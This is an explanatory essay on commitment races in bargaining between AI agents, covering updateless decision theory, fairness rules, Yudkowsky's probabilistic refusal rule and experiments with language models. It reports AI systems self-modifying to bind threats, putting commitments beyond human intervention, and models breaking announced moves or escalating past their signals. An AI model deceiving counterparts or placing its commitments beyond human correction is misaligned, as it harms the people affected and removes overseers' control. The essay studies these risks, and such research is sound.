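UDT 2 can work with inaccurate early beliefs, but they have to reflect how inaccurate they are, so that the agent doesn't choose too soon. Ideally, Demski would want them to allow for everything later computation might show, so that a policy chosen early would respond sensibly to whatever the agent worked out afterwards. He wrote in 2019 that nobody had found a way to form such beliefs.

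Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, worries that an agent may fix its policy while it still has wild opinions about important subjects. Such an agent has a *trapped prior*, because its early beliefs lead it not to use the information that would correct them. For example, an agent might believe, after a few seconds of thought, that anyone who thinks about game theory loses bargaining power, and so commit without thinking further. The belief may be false, but the agent won't act on evidence against it because it expects that doing so would weaken its bargaining position.

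Kokotajlo argues that an agent will weigh the benefits of learning more against the benefits of committing early, and that the race will push it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Even a capable agent may not yet be wise enough at that point to foresee the bad outcome and make a better commitment. He compares this to the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the total prize grow, or stopping the game and taking the larger share. Both do better if they keep passing for a while, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

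Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an agent gullible enough to hurry because others might commit first would fall for many other silly arguments, and so would be harmless. He hopes this is true but doesn't think we should rely on it.

A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggested that an agent shouldn't put superhuman amounts of computation into any particular decision theory yet, because any theory we have now may contain flaws that others could exploit. The agent should first use its computation to look for better theories. This is sensible if nobody gains an advantage in the meantime, but if another agent commits while the first is still looking, the first may end up with the smaller share of the gains.

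Rash commitments might also be bad for an agent's survival. With *r* = 0.5, demanding 8 without looking is worth twice as much on average as yielding, but it leads to a clash half the time. If an agent had to get something from every bargain to survive, it would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten, whereas an agent that always yielded would survive them all. Soto compares an agent that relies heavily on its prior to a gambler who maximises expected winnings and goes broke. He doesn't think this settles which kind of agent will be common, since agents that always yield may lose most of their resources to bullies.

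### Should an updateless agent fear information?

So far, learning about B has looked dangerous because of what A may do with the information. Soto shows that a similar problem arises with learning mathematical facts. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, counting even as tails and odd as heads.

If you don't know the digit, both cases look equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. If you have computed that the digit is even and you act on this knowledge, you refuse to pay, because you know the other case was impossible. A predictor that foresaw your calculation would expect you to refuse. But knowing more mathematics is useful for many other purposes.

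Soto concludes that there is a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of being updateless. The trade-off would disappear if an agent knew exactly when each benefit would arise. For instance, if the digit were useful only for answering a quiz question, the agent could compute it, answer the question and then forget it. But agents usually don't know in advance which situations they will face, or even what they might learn.

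Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised UDT's forerunner, timeless decision theory, objected to the idea that updateless agents should fear information. An updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. If it learns that the digit is even, it pays anyway. In Yudkowsky's view, avoiding harm from information is the whole point of being updateless. He allowed one exception, in which another agent punishes the updateless agent for knowing something, but he thought the other agent would have to lose by doing this.

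This is a good answer to the π example. It also applies to the row of the ten-unit table in which A looks at B and then yields. A loses the larger share there because it is ready to yield, not because it looks, as it could look and still demand 8.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn without harm, and said he had exaggerated when he described such agents as scared. The problem, he said, is whether agent A should let its *actions* depend on what it learns. If they depend on the policy of its counterpart B, A can avoid a clash if B won't move, but B can also influence A by choosing a policy that A will yield to. A has to decide how much to let its actions depend on B before it knows which kind of counterpart B is.

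The earlier policy of yielding only to agents that would have demanded 8 anyway shows what A has to guess. Suppose a fraction *e* of best-responders can make themselves look as if they had always been fixed on 8. A yields to these as well, so the policy earns an average of

2 + 6*r*(1 − *e*).

This is more than the 8*r* that A would get by demanding 8 without using what it learns, as long as *r* is below 1/(1 + 3*e*). If no best-responder can disguise itself, using the information is better whenever B might be fixed. If half of them can, it is better only when *r* is below 0.4. If all of them can, the limit is 1/4, as it was when A simply yielded.

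So a perfectly updateless agent might use the information or ignore it, depending on its prior estimates of *r* and *e*. Another updateless agent may make different estimates, so their policies can clash. Yudkowsky's answer shows that information need not hurt an agent by its own judgment, but not that two agents who each do what looks best from their own priors will avoid a race.

A commenter suggested that an agent could learn everything first and then decide which information to use. Soto replied that this decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could still influence it through that information. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is being updateless in the ordinary way.

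Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will automatically solve the problem. A powerful enough Go program can beat any human, but becoming more powerful doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be similar, because as agents get better at finding ways to cooperate, they also get better at finding ways to take a larger share. Soto accepts that cooperation might improve faster, but thinks this needs its own argument.

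### Committing late, as if one had committed early

An agent may not need to hurry to commit. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post described UDT as the power to travel back in logical time. When an agent faces a threat, it can ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of the situation beforehand, with the intelligence it has now, and then do that. It can wait to see which situation arises and calculate only what it needs, instead of planning for every possible one in advance.

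With this method, Alice doesn't need a policy about theft before Bob steals from her. If he can predict that she will later work out such a policy and follow it, he is already deterred. The commenter accepted that an agent using this method would be harder to predict than one with a simple rule, which could put it at a serious disadvantage in some situations.

Kokotajlo replied that the hard part is specifying what the agent should imagine. Its present intelligence includes things it has learned since it would have committed, and it has to decide which of these to keep. If it keeps too much, the imagined commitment becomes useless. Suppose A finds that B is fixed on demanding 8 and asks what it would have committed to. If A imagines itself already knowing B's demand, it would commit to taking 2, so it yields just as it would have without the exercise.

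If A leaves out too much, it relies on its first impressions. It might once have believed that *r* was 0.5, which made demanding 8 the best policy. If it demands 8 now, both agents get nothing. A could try to keep what it has learned about game theory and leave out only what it knows about B. But much of what it knows about game theory may be knowledge of how agents like B behave, so there may be no clean way to separate the two. Kokotajlo recalled several proposals for making this separation and thought that each had failed in a different way.

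He had been tempted to commit early himself. When he first heard about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. When commenters asked what would have gone wrong, he said that every version he knew of would probably have led to disastrous behaviour, but he had no clear example. His experience is therefore better evidence that commitments are hard to judge in advance than that updatelessness has any particular flaw. In *The Commitment Races problem*, he also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have made that threat binding.

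### Updating on computations alone

Another proposal is to be updateless about observations but not about computations. Such an agent would pay Omega after seeing a real coin land tails, but would use anything it could work out by thinking. The commenter who suggested this to Soto argued that it never discourages clear thinking, so the agent has no reason to commit before it has thought enough. The agent still cooperates in most of the realistic cases that make updatelessness attractive.

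If Omega used a digit of π, the agent would lose money because it would compute the digit and refuse to pay. The commenter was willing to accept this and doubted that such situations would be common.

Soto replied that bargaining creates situations with the same structure. B's demand is the output of a program, so an agent that updates on computations treats the demand as settled and takes 2, as the proof-searching program did. Such an agent stays out of the commitment race, but it can lose to any agent that joins. If every agent adopted the proposal, none would have a reason to commit early out of fear of the others. But each could then gain by committing early anyway, and A can't be sure that all the agents it bargains with have adopted the proposal.

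Soto also questioned whether there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that we can't neatly divide truths that depend only on meaning or logic from truths that depend on how the world is. For example, an agent that reads a digit of π from a screen has made an observation, but it has learned a mathematical fact that it could have computed. Soto thought that capable agents might in practice agree on how to classify such cases. He was more worried that some of them would see an advantage in not updating on computations, and would therefore commit before their beliefs had time to converge.

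The commenter granted that the proposal gives up some value, but pointed out that the agent could still make a specific commitment when it saw a need for one. However, the agent would have to make that commitment before doing the computation it wanted to ignore, so it would face the original question of how long to think first.

### When similar agents make the same choice

Ten years before Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai discussed on LessWrong whether an agent could benefit from having less computing power than its opponent. Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should never regret having more, because it can always use less. Dai replied that this isn't always an option. If the agent decides to use less, its opponents may do the same, because their decisions are correlated with its own.

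This would weaken the case for committing without looking. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability *m*, and the payoffs are those of the original ten-unit game, with looking in place of waiting. Committing is worth 8(1 − *m*) to A, and looking is worth 5*m* + 2(1 − *m*). Looking is better when *m* is above 6/11, or about 55%, which is only slightly higher than the 50% match A would expect if B chose by coin toss.

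This calculation is relevant only if A treats its choice as evidence about B's choice, or as determining it. An agent that follows causal decision theory would dismiss the calculation, as it dismisses the argument for cooperating with a copy of itself. A also needs a good estimate of *m* before it has examined B. Two agents with the same design may well choose alike, but agents that developed in different universes might not. B does best if A wrongly believes their choices are linked, because A then looks while B commits.

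Yudkowsky found it odd to imagine rational agents competing to be more stupid. He argued that if both agents want to move first in logical time, this is a strong reason to think that neither will succeed. Dai returned to the discussion after Kokotajlo published his post, and thought that correlated decisions might let agents avoid the race to think as little as possible. But he was uneasy about having to rely on such reasoning to decide how long to let an AI think before it makes any commitments. He preferred to find out how people become less confused about such questions, so that an AI could learn to do the same.

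## How do agents end up locked into incompatible demands?

Two agents that each demand 8 of ten units clash because both want more than half, but agents that are trying to be fair can clash too. In Kokotajlo's main example in *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, decide that nobody should be able to bully them, and modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they learn about each other many years later, they end up in all-out war.

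People also disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo recalls a board game in which a friend told him, roughly, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move." The people he plays with consider this normal and part of the fun, but he suspects most people would call it unsportsmanlike or even bullying.

### Two fair demands that don't fit together

Kokotajlo suggests that one agent might regard any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, while the other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*. Both are standard rules for dividing something fairly. In the original ten-unit game, both rules give each side 5, so two agents that tested their definitions on that game would find no disagreement.

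Now suppose that B can't use more than 5 units. If *a* is A's payoff and *b* is B's, the possible deals satisfy

*a* + *b* ≤ 10 and *b* ≤ 5,

and both agents get 0 if there is no deal.

The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. If the agents use all ten units, the product is *b*(10 − *b*), which is largest when *b* is 5, so each agent gets 5.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could get. If A could get at most 10 and B at most 5, A should get twice as much as B, which gives A about 6.67 and B about 3.33.

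An agent could reasonably hold either view. B's limit only rules out deals that give B more than 5, and the Nash solution wouldn't have chosen any of those. A supporter of the Nash solution can ask why B should get less when they are removed. A supporter of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can reply with a case where a new deal, giving A 8 and B 4, becomes possible. The Nash solution switches to it, because 8 × 4 is more than 5 × 5, so B loses a unit even though the agents have more options. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, adding this deal makes both agents better off.

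The table shows the total demand in the game without the extra deal, depending on which rule each agent insists on.

| | B insists on Nash | B insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on Nash** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 3.33 = 8.33 |
| **A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 6.67 + 5 = 11.67 | 6.67 + 3.33 = 10 |

The agents clash only if A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution. If they swapped rules, they would leave 1.67 units unclaimed. Neither agent needs to have picked its rule for its own advantage, since each may have settled on a rule long before it knew whom it would meet or which of them would have the limit. If two agents with different rules met in many bargains like this one, and the limit were assigned at random, they would clash half the time.

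Insisting on a rule can also be reasonable given what an agent believes. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *q* that B shares its rule. Insisting on 6.67 then has an expected value of 6.67*q*, while a demand for 5 succeeds under either rule, so A should insist if *q* is above 3/4. B can insist on 5 or safely ask for 3.33, so it should insist if its own estimate is above 2/3. If each is 80% sure that the other shares its rule, both insist and both get nothing. An agent that has worked out a definition of fairness could easily be that confident that others will reach the same one.

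Kokotajlo's agents also punish each other. Suppose each spends 1 unit to reduce the other's payoff by 4, so that a clash leaves both at −5. A should then insist only if *q* is above about 86%, and B only if its estimate is above about 83%. The prospect of punishment makes insisting less attractive, but carrying it out makes a clash much worse. Each agent may see the other's punishment as further bullying.

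A commenter on Kokotajlo's post said, without giving details, that they had seen similar conflicts among people who were trying to be rational. These people's groups were coordinating on slightly different principles, which led them to punish each other in the manner of a *grim trigger*, a strategy that responds to one breach by never cooperating again.

### Agents trained on different rules

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues produced clashes of this kind between small AI systems that learn from rewards. In one of their games, two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

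Three reasonable rules lead to three different ways to play. A player that wants the largest total prefers Bach, which gives 5 units in all instead of 4. A player that wants the worse-off side to do as well as possible prefers Stravinsky. The Nash solution is to choose between them by tossing a coin that both players can see, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5.

Some of the agents were given an explicit rule of this kind, and each learned to cooperate according to its rule and to punish a partner that defected. Agents that had trained separately were then paired. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, they typically still cooperated. In the bargaining games, agents with the same rule did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and agents with different rules did much worse.

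In a more complicated game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Coins that the players had to collect together gave the largest total reward but benefited one player more, so a rule that penalizes inequality would sometimes let the player who benefited less take a coin alone. Some agents treated this as defection and punished it, much as Kokotajlo's agents do. The players could observe each other's moves and knew each other's rewards, so contact doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake.

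Stastny and colleagues also built more flexible agents that accepted several rules. If such an agent noticed its partner following a different fair rule, it picked again at random from its own list. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, coordination then failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. But a partner can exploit a flexible agent by refusing to consider any rule except its own favourite, which the flexible agent then ends up following. An agent therefore faces much the same choice over rules as over demands, because accepting more rules makes failure less likely but gives a partner more to gain from being stubborn.

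### Why the clash is hard to undo

Two business partners with the same disagreement could explain their reasons to each other. Each might realise that the other was trying to be fair, and they could split the difference, giving A 5.83 and B 4.17. Agents that only predict each other can't talk, so A can learn that B objects only by examining B's program or reasoning about what B would do.

Even if A learns that B honestly disagrees about what is fair, A may not be able to respond. A fixed its demand so that nothing it later learned about B could change it, because a bully would also claim to be acting fairly if that made A back down. A's policy can treat an honest disagreement differently only if A allowed for one when it committed, which was before it knew B's definition of fairness.

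The agents may not notice that a deal has failed. In the earlier example of T, which values time, and S, which values space, failure means that T doesn't run S's program and S doesn't run T's. Each is in its own universe and can't see what the other has left undone. A strike, by contrast, harms both sides every day. Economists' models of such standoffs often let one side's commitment lapse after a while, but a permanently fixed policy doesn't lapse.

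An apology might also come too late. The same commenter thought that an agent that had punished someone by mistake could admit it, pay compensation, and make a sacrifice to prove it was sincere. The commenter then imagined a counterpart that simulates the agent for only 100 cycles, and so never finds out that the agent realises its mistake on cycle 101. The agent's change of heart can affect the counterpart's decision only if the counterpart predicts it. But if the counterpart predicts that the agent will relent whenever the counterpart holds firm, the counterpart has a reason to hold firm.

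Suppose both agents could still reconsider, but without communicating. If A alone relents, each gets 5. If B alone relents, A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33. If both relent, A gets 5 and B gets 3.33, which leaves 1.67 units unclaimed. Each therefore prefers the other to relent. This game has an equilibrium in which A holds out a third of the time and B a quarter of the time, so they clash in only about 8% of cases. Once both demands are fixed, they clash every time and lose all ten units over a disagreement about 1.67.

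*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* had a flaw in its original argument. After finding it, the author made a narrower claim, that the proposal might still prevent a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

### How likely are agents to race?

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he wrote in 2019 that he wasn't certain the problem was big. By September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about. Some of his reasons for expecting AI systems to do worse than people are disputed.

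One way agents can get locked into incompatible demands is by changing their own code to bind themselves. A commenter argued that this ability should make agents more cautious about committing. People hesitate to swear serious oaths even though they can break them, so an agent that could never go back on a commitment should hesitate far more. Kokotajlo replied that the race would still push agents to commit sooner than would be best for all of them.

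He also expects AI systems to convince others more easily that they are committed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI system's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more decisions to it. Nobody could then stop the system from carrying out a threat by mistake, for example after a false alarm in a nuclear submarine. But another commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that reading an agent's code would always show whether it was committed. A driver in a game of Chicken, for example, could throw away the steering wheel while relying on a friend to fit a new one at the last moment.

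Kokotajlo also doubts that concern for reputation will restrain AI systems much, partly because the threats they face might be so devastating that giving in looks better than protecting a reputation. And he wants AI systems to make brutal threats less often than people do.

#### Does bargaining position matter much?

One commenter argued that raw power, including intelligence, will always matter more than skill in negotiation. If you can do me at most *X* harm, even a perfectly timed threat can't push me more than *X* below my best outcome. You have little influence over me if *X* is small, and if it is large, you are probably so powerful that you hardly need my cooperation. On this view, blackmail matters only if the two sides are similarly strong or if destroying things is much easier than creating them, and the commenter thought both unlikely.

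The commenter's main exception was acausal trade between universes, but the commenter was sceptical that such trade is real. Kokotajlo agreed that one AI system on Earth might become so powerful that bargaining hardly mattered, but replied that agents able to make commitments might still make them, and would still face pressure to make them too early.

The objection is weakest in acausal bargaining. However strong A is, it can't use force against B in another universe, so it can't take B's share of a deal that needs B's cooperation. Power still affects how much is at stake, because an agent that can already get most of what it wants in its own universe loses little if a bargain fails.

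#### How many agents would give in?

Kokotajlo later became more optimistic, though he kept the problem among his top priorities. He expects many agents to have defences against exploitation, which they might have learned from experience or inherited from whatever process produced them. This makes a hardline commitment less tempting, because fewer counterparts will best-respond to it. A hardline agent that meets agents with such defences will waste resources or get into fights, and others might even gang up on it in advance.

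Suppose a fraction *r* of A's counterparts are best-responders, while the rest will split the ten units evenly but refuse anything worse. Demanding 8 then earns A 8*r* on average, while demanding 5 always earns 5, so the larger demand is better only if *r* is above 5/8. In the earlier calculation, where the other counterparts were fixed on 8, *r* only had to be above 1/4. If those who refuse also retaliate and leave A at −4, the threshold rises to 3/4.

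Kokotajlo adds that understanding commitment races gives an agent a reason to stop being a pure consequentialist, and that an agent won't start out as one unless someone builds it that way. But he thinks developers might build such an agent, knowingly or not. An AI system could also learn to reason this way early on, because standard theories of rational choice recommend it and it works well in many situations.

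A commenter replied that agents making hardline demands may reason just as the defended agents do. They may bind themselves never to compromise because they fear that compromising would lose them bargaining power. Kokotajlo agreed that such agents could hurt a defended agent, although they would gain nothing by it. He suspected that some asymmetries favour fairness and cooperation, but wasn't confident that they are strong enough to solve the problem.

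Defences that rely on different definitions of fairness can also cause clashes, as they do in his original example. Well-defended agents might have this problem even if few of them are bullies, unless advanced agents all converge on one definition, and people also dispute whether they would.

Kokotajlo bases his optimism partly on human society. He observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnappers don't take a tenth of the population every year, because governments suppress kidnapping. If AI systems handled such conflicts about as well as people do, he would expect them to talk, squabble, perhaps fight now and then, and eventually set up a stable society. The comparison applies less well to acausal bargaining, where the agents can't talk and no government can enforce norms between them.

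Another commenter thought that people handle threats badly, pointing out that governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. The commenter also thought that exploitation could become much worse than it is today. A human exploiter has to keep workers alive and prevent rebellions, but a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

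### What have language models done?

Experiments with language models give some evidence about how current AI systems treat demands and commitments. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with the models making 826,990 decisions. One of the games was the *Nash demand game*, in which each player names a share and both get what they asked for only if the shares add up to no more than the total available.

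When models from different developers played each other, they typically demanded between 32% and 51% of the total. Two demands in this range almost always add up to no more than the total. However, the players name their shares at the same time, so neither can gain by fixing a demand first and making the other respond to it.

The models differed much more in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. The tenth and last round is especially relevant to Kokotajlo's question about how many agents are pure consequentialists, because a player that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to cooperate there. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in round ten.

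Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that Claude doesn't apply the reasoning that leads to defection. Cooperation rates can also change quickly between model generations. They fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models, so the results may be a poor guide to later systems.

Models may also disagree about whether an announcement is a commitment. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models play six games in groups for ten rounds. In each round, a model privately wrote down its intention, announced a move to the others, and then chose what to do. When models broke their announcements, they had usually planned to, in over 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement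 in another.

Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as *cheap talk*, meaning statements they could break without penalty. This difference produced gaps in their payoffs that began in the first round and lasted for all ten, and it could do so even if the models agreed about what was fair.

Language models also seem familiar with Schelling's tactics. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini was the most inclined to treat unpredictability as a strategy. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than its signals 70% of the time, so a counterpart that relied on them would have underestimated it.

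*GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model its counterpart has signed a legally binding agreement to take a certain action and must pay damages if it breaks the agreement. These prompts can be used to study how a model responds to someone else's commitment. Studying a commitment race would also require giving the model a chance to commit first.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, came closer to the setting of acausal bargaining by having models write programs that can read each other's code. They first tested whether models could understand such programs by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all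 the meaningful names in the code.

They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let the agents rewrite their programs after seeing their opponents' code and the results. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

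The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first of ten rounds of rewriting. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what they had seen in earlier rounds. A true acausal bargain has no earlier rounds to observe, so agents would have to read or predict each other, or rely on imagined rounds.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game with similar incentives. A program with a fixed hardline policy gives its opponent a reason to yield in the ten-unit game, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

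Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied models that can't communicate. A commenter thought the results showed that models have *superrational* tendencies, meaning they tend to choose as if similar reasoners will make the same choice. The commenter added that different models would need further, possibly quite advanced, abilities to cooperate successfully this way.

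None of these experiments tests a commitment race directly. Researchers could test one by having two models play the ten-unit game through programs, and letting each model choose whether to fix its demand before or after reading the other's program. They could then measure how often the models commit before reading, and how often their demands are incompatible.

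## Can a policy of refusing unfair demands end the race?

An agent that demands 8 without looking gains only if its counterpart then settles for 2. Yudkowsky thinks this fully explains commitment races. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that they occur only between agents that act foolishly when someone appears to be committed. If agents refused unfair demands often enough, nobody would gain by fixing such a demand early or have a reason to hurry.

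Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory because he didn't believe that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends the same suspicion towards any argument that whoever moves first in logical time gets nine of the ten units, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

### Accepting just often enough

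Yudkowsky's rule is easiest to follow in the ultimatum game, where the responder can only accept or refuse the proposer's division. In the version in *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the players play only once, so the responder can't build a reputation by refusing.

Suppose the responder thinks that each side should get 5, but the proposer demands 6. Always accepting such demands would let the proposer gain 1 by being greedy, while always refusing them would remove that incentive but leave both sides with nothing. Yudkowsky would have the responder accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, which is worse than asking for 5. The responder accepts any demand *d* above 5 with a probability slightly below 5/*d*, so the proposer never gains by asking for more than 5.

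| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer expects (just under) | Responder expects (about) | Responder gets by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

Under this policy, the responder expects to get less from an unfair demand than it would by always accepting. If the proposer demands 6, the responder expects about 3.33 units instead of 4. It still does much better than Parfit's threat-ignorer, who would refuse every time and get nothing.

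The probability has to be slightly below 5/*d* because at exactly 5/*d* the proposer wouldn't care whether it asked for 5 or more. In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a blog post about the 2024 American election, Yudkowsky widens the margin as the demand grows, so that the proposer's expected payoff keeps falling.

The idea also appears in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post by Mikhail Samin. A commenter there described a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. A proposer facing this rule also does best by offering half, but the responder accepts an offer of 4 out of 10 only 40% of the time and refuses half of all fair offers. Samin replied that Yudkowsky's rule is better because it lets the responder accept as often as possible without becoming exploitable.

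The responder accepts with the same probability however early the proposer fixed its demand. A proposer that committed before the responder existed still expects slightly less than 5, so it can't do better by committing even earlier in logical time. Yudkowsky adds that he isn't at war with an agent that demands 6, and wouldn't try to work out what it values so that he could threaten it in return.

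People already behave a little like this. According to *Ultimatum Game*, subjects in experiments almost always accept half of the money and refuse more often as the offer gets smaller. That doesn't show that they are following Yudkowsky's reasoning, since they may just be annoyed.

#### When a clash is worse than no deal

In some bargains a refusal destroys more than the gains from the deal. Suppose a clash leaves both agents at −*L*, and B demands 8 when A thinks 5 is fair. If A yields with probability *p*, B expects 8*p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is below 5 when

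*p* < (5 + *L*)/(8 + *L*).

With *L* = 0 the limit is 5/8, as before. With *L* = 100 it is about 97%, so A needs to refuse only about once in 36 times. A needs to risk a clash less often when B has more to lose from one.

A's average payoff is then about −0.83, compared with 2 if it always yielded and −100 if it always refused. The policy leaves A about 2.83 units worse off than always yielding. In general, ignoring the small margin, this difference is 3(2 + *L*)/(8 + *L*), which stays below 3 units however destructive a clash would be. But this is an average, and an agent that can't survive a single clash may not want to run even a small risk of one.

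A also has to know how much a clash would hurt B. Samin advises an agent not to give in if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. Such ignorance could be common in acausal bargaining, because B may be an alien mind whose values A has only guessed at.

### When both sides mean to be fair

Kokotajlo's two AI systems end up at war because each treats the other's idea of fairness as bullying. Yudkowsky designed his rule largely for such disagreements. He says its purpose is to minimise losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed.

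*Probabilistic Negotiation* presents the rule as a lesson for children. When someone offers a 7:3 split, a child accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7. The teachers stress that the child isn't retaliating, because the offer could be an honest mistake. The child refuses just often enough that nobody gains by distorting their estimate of what is fair. If everyone knows this, a refusal doesn't have to lead to a feud.

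In the earlier case where B could use at most 5 units, A demanded 6.67 under one standard rule of fairness and B demanded 5 under another. With both demands fixed, they lost all ten units. If B instead follows Yudkowsky's rule, it accepts A's demand with a probability just below 5/6.67, or 75%, because it thinks A should get 5. A then expects just under 5 units and B about 2.5, so on average they lose about a quarter of the ten units instead of all of them.

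If B makes the demand, the loss is somewhat larger. A thinks B should get 3.33, so A accepts B's demand for 5 only about two thirds of the time, and they lose about a third of the surplus on average.

Unlike the ultimatum game, an acausal bargain doesn't give either side the role of proposer. Suppose each agent holds to its own demand but independently gives way with the probability that the rule prescribes. A gives way about two thirds of the time and B about three quarters. Both hold out in about one case in twelve. Both give way in half of all cases, which leaves 1.67 units unclaimed. On average they lose about 17% of the surplus, and neither needs to persuade the other that its definition of fairness is right.

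Bargaining over several rounds creates further problems for this policy. Suppose a proposer demands 9, then 8 if the responder refuses, then 7 if it refuses again. If the responder treats each demand as a separate game, it will probably accept one of the unfair ones. A commenter on Samin's post suggested refusing every later offer that is worse than fair. Samin answered that a proposer could still demand 9, get it about half the time, and offer an even split whenever the responder refused, for an average of about 7.

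Samin would instead reject every opening offer and apply the rule only to the proposer's last one. The commenter pointed out that a proposer may have an honest reason to return with a better offer, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought. The responder often can't distinguish this from a bargaining trick, and the commenter saw no strategy that allowed for honest revisions without also rewarding tricks.

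### What if some agents can't be deterred?

The rule keeps B from gaining by a demand for 8 as long as everyone B might meet follows it. Suppose instead that a fraction *y* of responders always yield, while the rest follow the rule. B then expects

8*y* + 5(1 − *y*) = 5 + 3*y*,

less the small margin. If the margin holds B to 4.9 units against the responders that follow the rule, demanding 8 pays as soon as about 3% of responders always yield. The rule makes greed almost free for the proposer, so even a few easy targets can make it profitable.

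If all the other responders refused outright, B would earn only 8*y*, and would gain by demanding 8 only if more than five eighths of responders yielded. Refusing more often therefore deters better, but it wastes more when the disagreement is honest. With *y* = 0.2, making a demand for 8 unprofitable again would require the others to accept it no more than about 53% of the time, instead of 62.5%. Yudkowsky sets aside the case where an agent belongs to a partly exploitable population and its opponent is testing whether it can be exploited, which he acknowledges is more complicated.

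Agents that are stubborn whatever A does are a separate problem, because refusing them lowers A's payoff and deters nobody. Suppose a fraction *r* of A's counterparts always demand 8, and the rest would demand 8 only if that raised their expected payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A averages 5(1 − *r*) + 1.25*r*, which is better than yielding to everyone as long as *r* is below 0.8. If A refuses every such demand, the limit is 0.6, so probabilistic refusal gives A some protection against misjudging its counterparts.

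Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player, even if it seems unable to respond to others' actions. A commenter objected that a sensible driver swerves when a boulder rolls into the road, or when an animal too simple to reason about incentives runs at the car. But if agents yield to boulders, other agents have an incentive to appear just as unresponsive.

Samin answered that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that someone made to influence drivers. Another commenter gave a human example, in which a company sends out customer service staff with no authority to negotiate.

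A may be unable to tell which boulders are natural, as with rocks whose origins are hidden. A can avoid the question by applying the rule to every boulder, but then it sometimes crashes into natural ones for no benefit.

### Which side should adapt?

Soto replied to Yudkowsky that the rule looks reasonable only because it assumes the other player will adapt. That player could instead try to make Yudkowsky adapt.

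B can use the same kind of rule as A. Suppose B thinks its fair share is 7 and A's is 3. If A holds out for 5, B accepts with a probability just below 3/5, so A expects just under 3 and gains nothing by demanding more than B considers fair. B could also punish A more heavily the further A's idea of fairness is from B's. Each player's policy gives the other a reason to adopt that player's standard of fairness.

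If neither A nor B adapts, both do badly. When A proposes a 5–5 split, each expects about 3 units. When B proposes 7 for itself, B expects about 5 and A about 2.14.

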